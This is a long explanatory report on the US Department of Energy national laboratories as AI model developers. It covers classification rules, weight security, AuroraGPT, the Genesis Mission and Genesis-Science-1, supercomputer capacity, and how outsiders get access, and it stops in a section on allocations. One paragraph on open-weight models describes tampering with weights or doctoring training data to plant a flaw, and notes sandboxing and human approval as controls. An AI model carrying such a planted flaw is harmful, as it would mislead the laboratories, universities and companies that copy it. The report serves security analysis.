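# US Department of Energy National Laboratories as AI Model Developers and Their Security Record

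## The laboratories, model weights and the kinds of secret they hold

The United States Department of Energy (DOE) owns 17 national laboratories. The system grew out of the Second World War, when the government set up Los Alamos and Oak Ridge to develop the atomic bomb. Ever since, the laboratories have designed and maintained nuclear weapons and done open research in physics, chemistry, biology and energy. More recently, they have also become AI developers. They train models for science, run commercial models on their own machines, and lead the Genesis Mission, a national programme that, according to DOE's *Genesis Mission*, should double the productivity of American research within a decade.

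The same laboratories have lost nuclear secrets. In 1999 a panel of presidential advisers wrote that DOE had for two decades embodied "science at its best and security of secrets at its worst" (reprinted in the American Institute of Physics' *Science and Security at the Weapons Labs*, 1999). The question is how far that record should count against trusting the laboratories with valuable AI models. Models and weapon designs can both be stolen as computer files, but they differ in what a thief can do with them and in the law that protects them.

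### Government property, contractor staff

At 16 of the 17 laboratories, the government owns the site and a contractor employs the staff. The exception is the National Energy Technology Laboratory (NETL), which Anderson, in *The NETL Unique Advantage of Being a Government-Owned, Government-Operated Laboratory*, calls the only one that the government also operates. NETL (2026) still reports this arrangement and a workforce of about 1,500.

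The contractor model comes from the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme, which relied on outside organisations to recruit scientists quickly. Congress kept the model in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The government hires the contractor under a management and operating contract. According to the DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*, the government sets the aims of the research and imposes controls on security, safety and spending, while the contractor runs the laboratory from day to day. The contractor may be a university, a company or a consortium. For instance, the University of California runs Lawrence Berkeley, and a company called UT-Battelle runs Oak Ridge.

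In law these 16 laboratories are federally funded research and development centres. Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a background paper for Congress, identifies two defining features of such centres. The first is longevity. Contracts run for up to five years, but the government can keep renewing them, and Pacific Northwest has operated under the same contract since 1964. The second is access to government and suppliers' data, some of it sensitive or proprietary, that an ordinary contractor would not see. In exchange, the operator must avoid conflicts of interest and may not use what it learns to compete with private firms for federal research contracts. Many federal limits on pay and hiring do not apply to contractors, which was a major reason for the arrangement.

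DOE keeps a field office at each of these laboratories to supervise the contractor. It can replace a contractor that performs badly enough, as it did at Los Alamos in 2018 after health and safety problems. The new contractor was Triad National Security, a partnership of the Battelle Memorial Institute, the Texas A&M University System and the University of California. The University of California had also been part of the outgoing team.

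Employees of a private company hold Los Alamos's models on government property, and DOE's security rules apply to them through the company's contract. In July 2026 a single new order, the Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), replaced eight older security orders. But the old requirements stay in force in each contract until someone formally changes that contract, so two laboratories can be working under different rules for a time.

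### Science laboratories and weapons laboratories

Ten of the laboratories answer to DOE's Office of Science, three to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and four to other DOE offices. Congress created the NNSA after the espionage scandal of 1999. In *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, describes it as a separately organised agency within DOE. The spending figures below add up the amounts Gallo lists for each laboratory. They exclude NETL because it is not a contractor-run centre.

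| Overseen by | Laboratories | Federally funded research and development, fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Science | Ames, Argonne, Brookhaven, Fermi, Lawrence Berkeley, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Princeton Plasma Physics, SLAC, Thomas Jefferson | $7.9 billion |
| NNSA | Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore, Sandia | $10.7 billion |
| Other DOE offices | Idaho, National Laboratory of the Rockies, Savannah River, NETL | $2.7 billion (without NETL) |

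The three weapons laboratories, in other words, do half of the spending.

The Office of Science laboratories mostly do work they intend to publish. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science* (2024), the office conducts most of DOE's basic research, and its laboratories' work includes hosting large machines, such as accelerators and X-ray sources, for outside scientists funded by other agencies or private companies. Congress gave the office $8.24 billion for 2024, of which $190 million, a little over 2%, went to the budget line for safeguards and security.

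The weapons laboratories maintain the nuclear stockpile and hold its design secrets, but they also do a good deal of unclassified science, some of it with foreign researchers. The 1999 panel harshly criticized security but still wanted this collaboration to continue, and wrote that some of the foreign scientists had made contributions that left them "all but irreplaceable". Nuclear weapons money also goes to sites other than the three laboratories. NNSA runs five other sites in its own weapons complex, and GAO counts 13 more DOE sites, under other offices, that do work NNSA pays for. "Open laboratory" and "secret laboratory" are useful shorthand, but a given building, project or computer may not match the label.

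### What a weights file is

Most current AI models are neural networks: layers of simple calculating units that pass numbers to one another. A weight is the strength of one connection between two units. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe training as the repeated adjustment of these numbers. The model gets an example wrong, an algorithm shifts the weights a little so that the error shrinks, and the process repeats across an enormous body of data. What the developer has at the end is a very long list of numbers. (Strictly, the list also includes learned numbers called biases, and the term for the whole is parameters. In practice people say "weights" for all of it, and so does the rest of this text.)

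A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during or after training, often with the extra data needed to resume the run. Developers save checkpoints because training can take weeks and machines fail. The *Glossary* of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, counts the weights in intermediate checkpoints as model weights, along with those of fine-tuned models, which are existing models trained further on new data. Securing one model therefore usually means protecting many files. A checkpoint from late in a run may be nearly as good as the finished model, and it may be stored in a temporary directory that nobody thinks to secure.

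An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The developer cannot recall them, and users can run the model without being monitored. RAND's (2024) study of how to protect weights from theft excludes such models, since guarding one copy of a published file achieves nothing. But a laboratory that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own restricted data creates new weights, which are not public.

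### Stealing a model and stealing a design

RAND concentrates on weights because they hold, in one object, the result of everything spent on developing a model. Training a leading system took thousands of processor-years, a vast dataset and a lot of specialised engineering. The reported computing bill was $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone who steals the weights skips all of this, but still needs the model's architecture and computing power to run it. RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing cost under half a cent for about 750 words. The architecture, meaning the structure of the network before training, is small, known to many employees and possibly deducible from the weights. In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI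 are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, Jason Clinton, Anthropic's security chief, says that an attacker with the entire file has "the entire neural network".

A stolen model loses value as the field advances, because having it does not give the thief the knowledge to train the next one. The weights of the largest models also run to terabytes, and RAND argues that their size makes unauthorised copying easier to notice. Many scientific models are far smaller and would fit on a memory stick. But a specialised model is of little use to someone who does not know what its inputs and outputs represent, a problem that hardly arises with a chatbot.

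Someone who steals a weapon design still has much to do before having a weapon. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, gives what he calls an incomplete list of what a state needs besides the will to build a bomb: enriched uranium or plutonium, physicists, chemists, computing power, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, money, institutions that can manage a huge construction project, and somewhere to test the result. Much of what those people know is tacit. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* takes this term from the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who distinguish explicit knowledge, which documents and computer files can hold, from tacit knowledge, which nobody has written down and perhaps nobody could. In The Independent, the two sociologists give the example of wartime Los Alamos. The physicist Eugene Wigner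 advised a colleague, Edward Teller, not to join because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

An experiment at Livermore in the 1960s points the same way, though it is less comforting. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* relates that the laboratory picked three young physicists for their ignorance of nuclear weapons and asked them to produce a credible design from unclassified sources, which they did. A basic design was evidently never the main obstacle to building a bomb, so keeping one secret gives less protection than one might hope.

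All this protects the United States best against countries starting from nothing. A state that already builds warheads has the materials and the experienced people, so a stolen document on a more advanced design could save it years. The contrast with model weights is sharpest for those that don't build warheads. A criminal group or a small company could not use a warhead blueprint, but it could run a stolen model within days if it had suitable processors.

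### The categories of information

The laboratories hold five broad categories of information, some of which overlap. For example, a company's trade secrets can also be controlled unclassified information once the government holds them.

| Category | Why it is restricted | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Public | It isn't | Anyone |
| Controlled unclassified information | A law, regulation or government-wide policy requires protection, but the information is not classified | People who need it for an authorised government purpose |
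| Proprietary | A company or other owner supplied it in confidence | Whoever the agreement allows |
| National security information | An official has classified it under an executive order | People with a clearance and a need to know |
| Restricted Data | It concerns nuclear weapons or certain nuclear materials, and the Atomic Energy Act covers it | People with a suitable clearance, normally DOE's own, and a need to know |

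The Code of Federal Regulations defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning the design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons", together with data on producing special nuclear material (essentially plutonium and enriched uranium) and on using it to generate energy, except for anything the government has declassified or moved to another category. In the other classified category, national security information, a fact is classified only if an official decides it needs protection. New information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is presumed classified from the start, until DOE's Director of Classification rules on it, so people often call it "born secret". Restricted Data also never becomes public merely because a set number of years has passed, as national security information can.

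Restricted Data comes in three levels, according to the harm disclosure could cause: Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage" to national security, Secret for serious damage, and Confidential for undue risk to the common defence.

A clearance is the government's decision, after a background investigation, that a person is eligible to see classified information up to some level. DOE's highest is the Q clearance, which covers the most sensitive Restricted Data; the L clearance covers less. To see particular information, a cleared person must also have a need to know, meaning that their current work requires it. Someone decides this locally, case by case. A Livermore chemist with a Q clearance should not read warhead drawings unrelated to the chemist's project. Computer systems enforce these decisions through accounts and file permissions, and if those are too broad, a cleared employee can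 reach a lot of information that the job does not require.

### Where weights fit

The regulation on nuclear secrets names four kinds of classified information, none of which is defined by reference to AI. They are Restricted Data, national security information, and two offshoots of Restricted Data, one for the military use of weapons and one for foreign nuclear programmes. How a laboratory must protect a model's weights therefore depends on what went into the model, what the laboratory has promised and to whom, and where the file is.

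Whether a model's weights are classified usually depends most on its training data. Under the regulation, classified matter is anything in physical or electronic form that "contains or reveals classified information", and a weights file trained on warhead simulations could clearly meet that test. This is harder to determine for a weights file than for a document, because a reviewer cannot read the numbers and has to judge what a user might extract from the model. Restricted Data is defined by subject, regardless of who produced the information, and the regulation has a procedure for classifying information that private parties generate. A model trained entirely on open literature might therefore hold Restricted Data that nobody had put there, if it could work out new weapon designs.

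Contracts also determine how some model weights are protected. If a company lends a laboratory its commercial model, the weights are proprietary, and the agreement between them sets who may copy the file and what happens if it leaks. Protection can also depend on the computer that stores the weights, regardless of who owns them or whether they are public. If a laboratory copies a free open-weight model onto a classified computer, that copy is kept behind guards and locked doors, even though anyone can download the same file at home.

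The awkward case is a very capable, unpublished model trained on unclassified data. RAND would base the model's protection on the harm it could do in the wrong hands. The classification rules are based on the information a file contains or reveals, so unless the model holds nuclear or other classified information, they give a laboratory no reason to treat a file worth hundreds of millions of dollars as a secret.

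## The models the laboratories train, commission and host

The laboratories have not announced an in-house model of that kind. They train some models, commission others from companies, and download or borrow the rest. In 2024 DOE hoped to build large general models for science on its own machines. By late 2026 it was funding hundreds of smaller projects and looking to companies for the largest models.

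### AuroraGPT

AuroraGPT is the best-known language model that a laboratory has trained for itself. Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, named it after its supercomputer Aurora. Early in the project, according to TechRadar's *The GPT to rule them all*, Argonne was training a one-trillion-parameter model nicknamed ScienceGPT, but was testing the process on only 64 of Aurora's roughly 10,000 nodes (the separate computers that make up the machine).

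The models that Argonne has described since are much smaller. As the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *AuroraGPT* explains, the team took the design of Llama 3, Meta's open-weight language model, and resized its inner layers to suit Aurora's processors. It then trained the model on 2 trillion tokens (words and fragments of words). The facility labels this model as 7 billion parameters and gives the project's aim as 8 billion to 400 billion or more. A later version has only 2 billion parameters but was trained on nearly 8 trillion tokens.

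*AuroraGPT* (Thakur, 2025), a set of slides from Argonne, describes an internal project that the laboratory funds from its discretionary research money. The training material is mostly public, with terabytes of web text and a very large collection of scientific papers. Only one dataset in the slides, a 9-gigabyte collection of software, has a DOE label. Besides a model, the team wanted software for training on Aurora's Intel processors, better tests of how models handle scientific work, and an answer to whether scientific papers and data improve a model already trained on web text.

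Scientists at the laboratories were trying commercial models at the same time. Thakur reports that at an event on 28 February 2025, about 1,500 scientists at nine laboratories tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic on more than 2,800 problems from their own research. One Brookhaven researcher obtained a derivation in statistical mechanics that he believed nobody had achieved before, although the model made "quite a few errors" in its answers.

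### From FASST to Executive Order 14363

Argonne meant AuroraGPT as a pilot for a larger effort. In 2024 DOE proposed the Frontiers in AI for Science, Security and Technology (FASST) programme, in which the laboratories would build general-purpose models for science and national security. That July, Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced the Department of Energy AI Act, which would have authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years. The bill lapsed when the congressional term ended in January 2025.

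Congress gave DOE $150 million in the 2025 budget law for "transformational artificial intelligence models", available until September 2026, according to *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2025). That is a sixteenth of what FASST would have received in a single year.

President Trump then signed Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), on 24 November 2025. Section 3 requires the Secretary of Energy to build and run an American Science and Security Platform. The platform is to combine DOE's supercomputers and secure cloud computing, scientific datasets, AI agents (programs that plan and carry out a series of steps), equipment for automated experiments, and "domain-specific foundation models" (large models for one field of science that researchers can adapt to many tasks). An executive order cannot create money or legal authority,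 as Sokhansanj and Arnold stress, so most of the tasks with deadlines are inventories and plans.

| Deadline | Task for DOE | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days (23 January 2026) | Submit a list of at least 20 national challenges | DOE had a list of more than 20 by 17 March |
| 90 days (22 February) | Identify computing, storage and networks | No duty to publish |
| 120 days (24 March) | Identify the first datasets and models, and plan how to add outside data securely | No duty to publish |
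| 240 days (22 July) | Review the laboratories' capacity for robotic experiments | No duty to publish |
| 270 days (21 August) | Seek to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge | Video demonstration on 22 July |

Outsiders can check very little of this. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission* (2026) shows that the list of challenges existed by mid-March, but not whether it reached the White House in January. The demonstration came a month early. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) reports that, after several delays and false starts, DOE played a pre-recorded video to a full room in Washington, and that some of the audience felt let down. The order asked DOE only to "seek to demonstrate" an initial capability, so the department can fairly say that it met the deadline. But the video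 showed a system that the first 278 research teams were about to receive, and it was not evidence that anyone outside the development team had used it to do science.

Three clauses of the order deal with security. Section 3(b) requires the Secretary to run the platform so that it meets security requirements "consistent with its national security and competitiveness mission", including the rules on classification, the supply chain and federal cybersecurity. Section 5(c)(iii) requires DOE to set "uniform and stringent" rules for access to datasets, models and computers by collaborators from outside the government, and to make them comply with classification, privacy and export-control law. Section 5(c)(iv) requires procedures for "the highest standards of vetting and authorization" of users.

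The word "weights" does not appear in the order, and these clauses set no deadlines or measurable standards, such as the type of attacker a laboratory should be able to keep out. Much of 3(b) repeats law that would have applied anyway. The useful addition is probably the reference to competitiveness, which gives DOE grounds for guarding a valuable model even if it contains nothing classified. Section 5(c)(iii) also helps because it lists models alongside datasets as needing controlled access.

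A month after the order, when Sokhansanj and Arnold wrote, DOE had not yet decided who could use the platform or how it would vet them. The version DOE showed in July has a single sign-on that lets staff of a laboratory, university or company log in with their own institution's accounts. Gina Tourassi of Oak Ridge told FedScoop that setting this up had been an administrative challenge as well as a technical one. The single sign-on is convenient for researchers, but it makes the platform's security depend partly on how carefully each partner protects its accounts.

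### Awards and partners

DOE announced the first large awards, worth over $320 million, in December 2025. DOE's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025) divides them into four groups. The Transformational AI Models Consortium is to build "self-improving" models from DOE's data, and the American Science Cloud is to host and distribute models and data. Another 14 projects cover robotics and automated laboratories, and 37 smaller awards are for preparing data and developing models.

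A separate models team draws on all 17 laboratories. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Models Team* lists its planned products, including commercial reasoning models that DOE and NNSA have tuned for their own work, foundation models for fields such as chemistry and materials, and surrogates, which learn to imitate slow simulations and give approximate answers much faster. The team is also building one searchable repository for all its models and agents. This should keep laboratories from duplicating each other's work, but an intruder would also find the whole collection listed there.

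Most of the individual projects came through a competition that opened in March 2026, from which DOE chose 278 in July. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects*, universities lead 168, DOE's laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organisations four, so many of the resulting models will originate with university teams. In October DOE added 12 larger awards worth $159 million, along with a few small ones, and put the first year's total at 297 projects. The topics range widely. Fermilab is to design microchips for extreme cold and radiation, Lawrence Berkeley is to automate particle accelerators, and the University of California San Diego is to enlarge a database of RNA structures fivefold so it can train models on the data.

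The Department of Energy's October announcement, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, where the department previously wrote AI, though many project titles keep the old term. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), traces the change to an executive order of 29 September that told federal agencies to adopt the phrase. In the department's documents since then, the phrase means AI of any sort, including a program that helps lay out a microchip, and doesn't imply that the department has a machine more intelligent than people.

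Companies have pledged far more to the Genesis Mission than Congress seems likely to provide. In October, 11 companies committed $2.4 billion, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*). The total had reached $2.5 billion by late November. These contributions are computing time, software and access to models rather than cash, and companies' own list prices may overstate their value. Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for DOE's AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027 (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). A Senate draft offers about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who directs the mission, told Wilkinson that "we are limited by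 funding". Gil has also denied reports that his office is taking money from other research to pay for Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

A scientist with donated credits for a commercial model typically sends questions to it over a network, and the weights stay with the company. The Genesis platform offers this kind of access through DOE's Model Access Gateway, where a user picks a model and receives a key.

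DOE also wants models that it can hold and alter, and in May 2026 it took on the American start-up Reflection AI as a supplier. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* reports that Reflection provides models that DOE can customise with its own data and, in exchange, uses DOE's computers during the research projects. The company's chief executive, Misha Laskin, argued that scientists need to take a model apart to understand it, as a rocket engineer would an engine. The announcement called Reflection the "foundational intelligence layer" for all 17 laboratories, although the company had not yet released a leading open-weight model and planned to do so later in the year.

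### Genesis-Science-1

DOE's most ambitious plan for an open-weight model is Genesis-Science-1 (GS1), which it announced in July 2026 with another start-up, Arcee AI of San Francisco. Arcee is small by industry standards. *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company's entire 2025 range of models cost about $20 million, salaries included. The largest of these, Trinity Large, has 400 billion parameters, but its "mixture of experts" design uses only 13 billion of them for any one token. That makes it much cheaper to train and run than its size suggests.

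Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) describes GS1, a planned "trillion-parameter-class" model built on the company's next generation of Trinity models. GS1 is meant to handle long scientific computing tasks, such as repairing old code, restarting a simulation that stopped halfway, or working out which of several conflicting logs to believe.

Arcee AI is responsible for securing the computing power, selecting the training data, and training and releasing Genesis-Science-1, according to its *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026). DOE's scientists supply material from the laboratories, define the research tasks, design the evaluations and judge whether the results are valid. The material may include experimental data, records of supercomputer runs and research software. Arcee has not named the owner of the machines it is using. If it rents them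 from a cloud company, as start-ups usually do, the unfinished weights are outside the laboratories and DOE's security orders do not cover them.

The Department of Energy (2026) launched the wider Genesis Open Models Initiative in August and invited universities, companies and research groups to contribute data, models and help with fine-tuning, with new deadlines about every three months. The first deadlines were 28 August for text and code and 14 September for exercises for the later stages of training.

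Arcee said in July that it would release the weights "later this year", with a technical report and public demonstrations. There was no sign of a release by early December 2026.

Once GS1 is public, nobody will have to steal the finished weights. Laboratory material can enter the project only after DOE has reviewed it for release, and the material that reviewers hold back stays on laboratory computers, where it is as attractive to a thief as before. If a reviewer lets something through by mistake, the model may learn it, and the release cannot be undone. Language models sometimes memorise passages, especially ones repeated many times in training, which is one reason Thakur gives for removing duplicate documents from AuroraGPT's training data.

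Unreleased versions of GS1 could also be worth stealing. A checkpoint copied in the autumn would give a rival the model some months early, perhaps without restrictions that Arcee adds in the final stage of training. After the release, laboratories could make private versions by fine-tuning GS1 on data they would never publish. DOE encourages this. *About Genesis-Science-1*, published by the department, lists adapting a model to a specialised field and running it on a laboratory's own systems among the reasons for wanting open weights.

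Openness does not prevent tampering, and it may make the consequences worse. Someone who altered the weights before release, or slipped doctored examples into the training data, could plant a flaw in a model that laboratories, universities and companies then copy. An open call for contributions is one way to attempt this. The Department of Energy (2026) puts each application through five gates: scientific fit, rights and handling, readiness of experts and evaluations, technical integration, and final selection. None is labeled a security check, though reviewers might look for sabotage during technical integration. DOE plans to run GS1 in sandboxes (closed-off software environments), without general access to the department's systems, and to have people approve decisions that affect safety or security. These controls would limit the damage from a corrupted model inside DOE, but someone who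 downloads the weights elsewhere could run the model without them.

### What DOE's machines could train

Arcee is finding its own computing power for GS1, although DOE owns some of the largest supercomputers in the world. A rough calculation shows what those machines could do if DOE gave one over to a single model. The number of arithmetic operations in a training run is:

accelerators × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

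An accelerator is a processor suited to AI arithmetic, and utilisation is the share of its peak speed that the run actually achieves. Aurora has 127,488 accelerator tiles, two to each of its Intel chips, according to Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora*. Intel's specifications imply a peak of about 400 trillion operations per second for each tile, using the 16-bit numbers common in training. Suppose that a run lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, and achieves 30% utilisation. Then Aurora would perform:

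127,488 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × 0.3 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

For newer systems, the table uses plans that DOE announced with Nvidia and AMD in October 2025. Argonne is to have two machines built from Nvidia's Blackwell chips, Equinox with 10,000 and Solstice with 100,000. Oak Ridge is to have Lux, which uses AMD's MI355X chips, and later a larger machine called Discovery. The Oak Ridge announcement didn't include the number of chips, so the table shows what every 10,000 chips in Lux would add.

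| Machine | Accelerators | Peak speed of each (operations per second) | Operations in 90 days at 30% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora, Argonne | 127,488 | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Equinox, Argonne | 10,000 | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 5.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Solstice, Argonne | 100,000 | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 5.8 × 10²⁶ |
| Lux, Oak Ridge | per 10,000 | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 5.8 × 10²⁵ |

(Nvidia advertised 2,200 exaflops for the two Argonne machines together, or 20 quadrillion operations per second for each chip. That is eight times the speed in the table because Nvidia was counting much less precise arithmetic.)

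Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. On the assumptions above, Aurora would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 76 days and Solstice in about 15.

The assumptions are generous, particularly for Aurora, whose 90-day total falls to 8 × 10²⁵ at 20% utilisation. Long runs also break down. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026), a lecture at an Argonne summer school, allotted about half an hour to starting a run and an hour to keeping it going through crashes and overloaded file systems. Argonne also shares Aurora among many research projects, so a three-month run on the whole machine would shut out all the others.

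The models actually trained on Aurora are tiny by comparison. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token. For the 7-billion-parameter AuroraGPT and its 2 trillion tokens, that gives 8.4 × 10²² operations, about 1/1,200 of 10²⁶. All of Aurora, at 30% utilisation, could perform those operations in an hour and a half.

Intel researchers have trained larger models on Aurora, but only briefly. The biggest that Vooturi and colleagues describe, Mula-220B-A10B, has 220 billion parameters, of which 10 billion are active. It was trained on only 100 billion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²¹ operations, fewer than AuroraGPT. The team wanted to test how well training scales across many processors. When they went from 384 tiles to 12,288, 32 times as many, training ran roughly 29 times as fast, or about 90% of the ideal speed-up. That is encouraging, but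 12,288 tiles is less than a tenth of Aurora.

Training Arcee's Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens took around 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DOE chose Arcee to build its flagship open model, but when Arcee published Trinity Large, every model it had trained had used less than a seventieth of 10²⁶ operations. GS1 may well narrow that gap.

The laboratories evidently have the hardware to train a leading model, but they would need to clear other work off a machine for months and have people who know how to use the time. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in models' abilities to better algorithms, many of which the companies keep secret. A laboratory using published methods would probably get a weaker model from 10²⁶ operations than Anthropic does.

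### Which models would be worth stealing

For the purpose of security, it helps to sort the laboratories' models by who did the training and what data went in.

| Kind | Example | Value to a thief |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory-trained | AuroraGPT; surrogates for simulations | Low for AuroraGPT; high for a few specialised models |
| Company-trained with laboratory data | Genesis-Science-1 | Low once public; higher before that |
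| Fine-tuned | Commercial reasoning models that DOE and NNSA adapt | Potentially the highest |
| Hosted only | Llama and similar models at Argonne; OpenAI's model at Los Alamos | None if the weights are public; very high if not |

AuroraGPT is a poor target for theft because it is small and trained mostly on public text, and Argonne plans to distribute its models to other scientists anyway. A surrogate model can be worth more, although its file may be even smaller. If it was trained on thousands of expensive simulations of a new reactor, for example, a competitor who copies it gets a good approximation of the results without paying for the supercomputer time. Few thieves could use such a specialised model, but those who could include foreign weapons programmes and rival companies in the same field.

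If NNSA fine-tunes a closed commercial model for weapons work, anyone who steals the new weights would get both the product of the company's whole investment and whatever the model learned from NNSA's data. Unlike a surrogate, the model would also answer questions in plain English. DOE has published little about how it tunes these models or where it keeps them. Tuning an open-weight model, as DOE plans to do with Reflection's, poses less risk to the supplier because only the laboratory's data needs protecting. Some adaptations don't involve sensitive data. The Genesis projects at Lawrence Berkeley that use Meta's image models start from weights that Meta has already published.

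Most of the models that laboratories only host are also free to download. Thakur lists about 30 on a service that Argonne runs for its own researchers, including Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen from China, OpenAI's open-weight models and four versions of AuroraGPT. Argonne stores copies of the weights on its own cluster, and the service had answered 8.7 million requests by September 2025. A thief would gain nothing by stealing those copies, but might be interested in the researchers' questions. The main exception is the model that OpenAI has installed on Venado, a classified supercomputer at Los Alamos. OpenAI does not publish that model's weights.

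## Open-science supercomputers: how outsiders get in and who holds the checkpoints

Aurora at Argonne and Frontier at Oak Ridge are open to outside researchers by design, unlike Venado, where only people with a clearance can access OpenAI's weights. Both machines belong to the leadership computing facilities, which give outsiders time on computers that few universities or companies could afford. An outsider with a good enough proposal can train a model there, and the checkpoints are then stored on the same system as many other projects' files.

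### Three routes to time on the machines

DOE grants this time as allocations, measured in node-hours (one node running for one hour). The largest share goes through INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment), which the Oak Ridge facility calls the "major means" by which scientists reach the country's fastest open machines (OLCF, 2026). The ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), named after DOE's Advanced Scientific Computing Research programme, favours work that interests the department, including risky projects and work on national emergencies. Each facility also has a smaller discretionary pool, mostly for teams that want to test their software before applying for more time.

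The table combines rules from INCITE, insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025) and OLCF's *New to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility?*.

| Route | Who may apply | Who decides | Share of the machine | Usual award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE | US and foreign researchers in universities, laboratories, companies and government | Managers of the two facilities, guided by an international panel's rankings | Up to 60% | 500,000 to 2 million node-hours, for one to three years |
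| ALCC | Researchers in national laboratories, universities and industry | DOE's Advanced Scientific Computing Research programme | 10% to 30% | Up to three years, with renewal each year |
| Director's discretionary | Teams preparing for larger runs | At Oak Ridge, the facility's own council and independent referees | About 10% of Frontier | 15,000 to 20,000 node-hours on Frontier, for up to a year |

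INCITE's reviewers assess a proposal's scientific merit, its method, the team, and whether the request for computing time is reasonable. They give potential impact the most weight. Applicants have to declare sensitive data and software, but none of the listed criteria concerns the harm a stolen result could do.

These shares leave room for many projects. Frontier has 9,408 nodes, so it could supply about 82 million node-hours a year running nonstop. INCITE's 60% would then cover 25 to 100 awards of the usual size, and the discretionary 10% would cover another 400 to 550. The real numbers must be lower because the machine needs maintenance, but each project brings a team, often from several institutions.

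A large award would also pay for a serious model. Aurora has 12 accelerator tiles in each node. With the same assumptions about speed and utilisation as before, 2 million node-hours give:

(2 × 10⁶) × 12 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × 0.3 × 3,600 ≈ 10²⁵ operations

That is a tenth of the 10²⁶ operations in Kaplan's comparison, but about eight times what Arcee used for Trinity Large. An outside team could therefore produce weights that somebody would want to steal.

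### The American Science Cloud

The Genesis Mission is bringing in more outsiders through the American Science Cloud, its shared platform for models and data. GovCIO's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026) reports that the first funding round gives 342 organisations access. DOE's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) lists the same number of participants: 157 companies, 142 universities, 16 national laboratories, 13 nonprofit organisations and 14 others. Companies are the largest group but lead few of the projects.

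The figure of 342 is best read as an upper limit for the first round, and far fewer may have logged in. Only teams approved for the Model Access Gateway can currently use the cloud, according to American Science Cloud's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and the lead scientist has to complete a planning questionnaire first. DOE also reserved the right to drop any selected project before funding it.

The gateway lets these teams query models without getting the model files. Features such as agent workflows are not yet active, according to American Science Cloud's *Model Access Gateway (MAG)*. In the longer term, American Science Cloud also intends to let DOE scientists train models on the leadership supercomputers and move data between sites, which matters more for model weights than the gateway does.

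So far, American Science Cloud's *Getting Started* lists logging in with an existing institutional account as an option only for DOE and eight of its laboratories, although DOE's July demonstration gave the impression that people would log in that way. People from almost all the universities and companies need a new account, with a password of at least 16 characters. The instructions do not mention the one-time codes that Argonne and Oak Ridge require for their supercomputers. Once someone has an account, the project's lead scientist or a deputy decides whether to let them in.

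Slides from Lawrence Livermore (LLNL (2026)) describe the platform as a federation of self-managed "data domains", each responsible for its own access controls, with no central office controlling access to everything. People who know the data will therefore decide who can use it, but protection will vary between domains. Lee (2026), in *The Genesis Mission has a security problem*, argues that the mission is moving faster than the security meant to protect it. Lee works for ShorePoint, a cybersecurity contractor, so he has an interest in that conclusion. DOE is admitting users slowly, which addresses part of his complaint until the platform opens up.

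### From proposal to login

Suppose a university team wins an INCITE award to train a large materials model on Frontier. Decisions made at this stage, before any checkpoint exists, largely determine how well OLCF will protect the checkpoints from theft.

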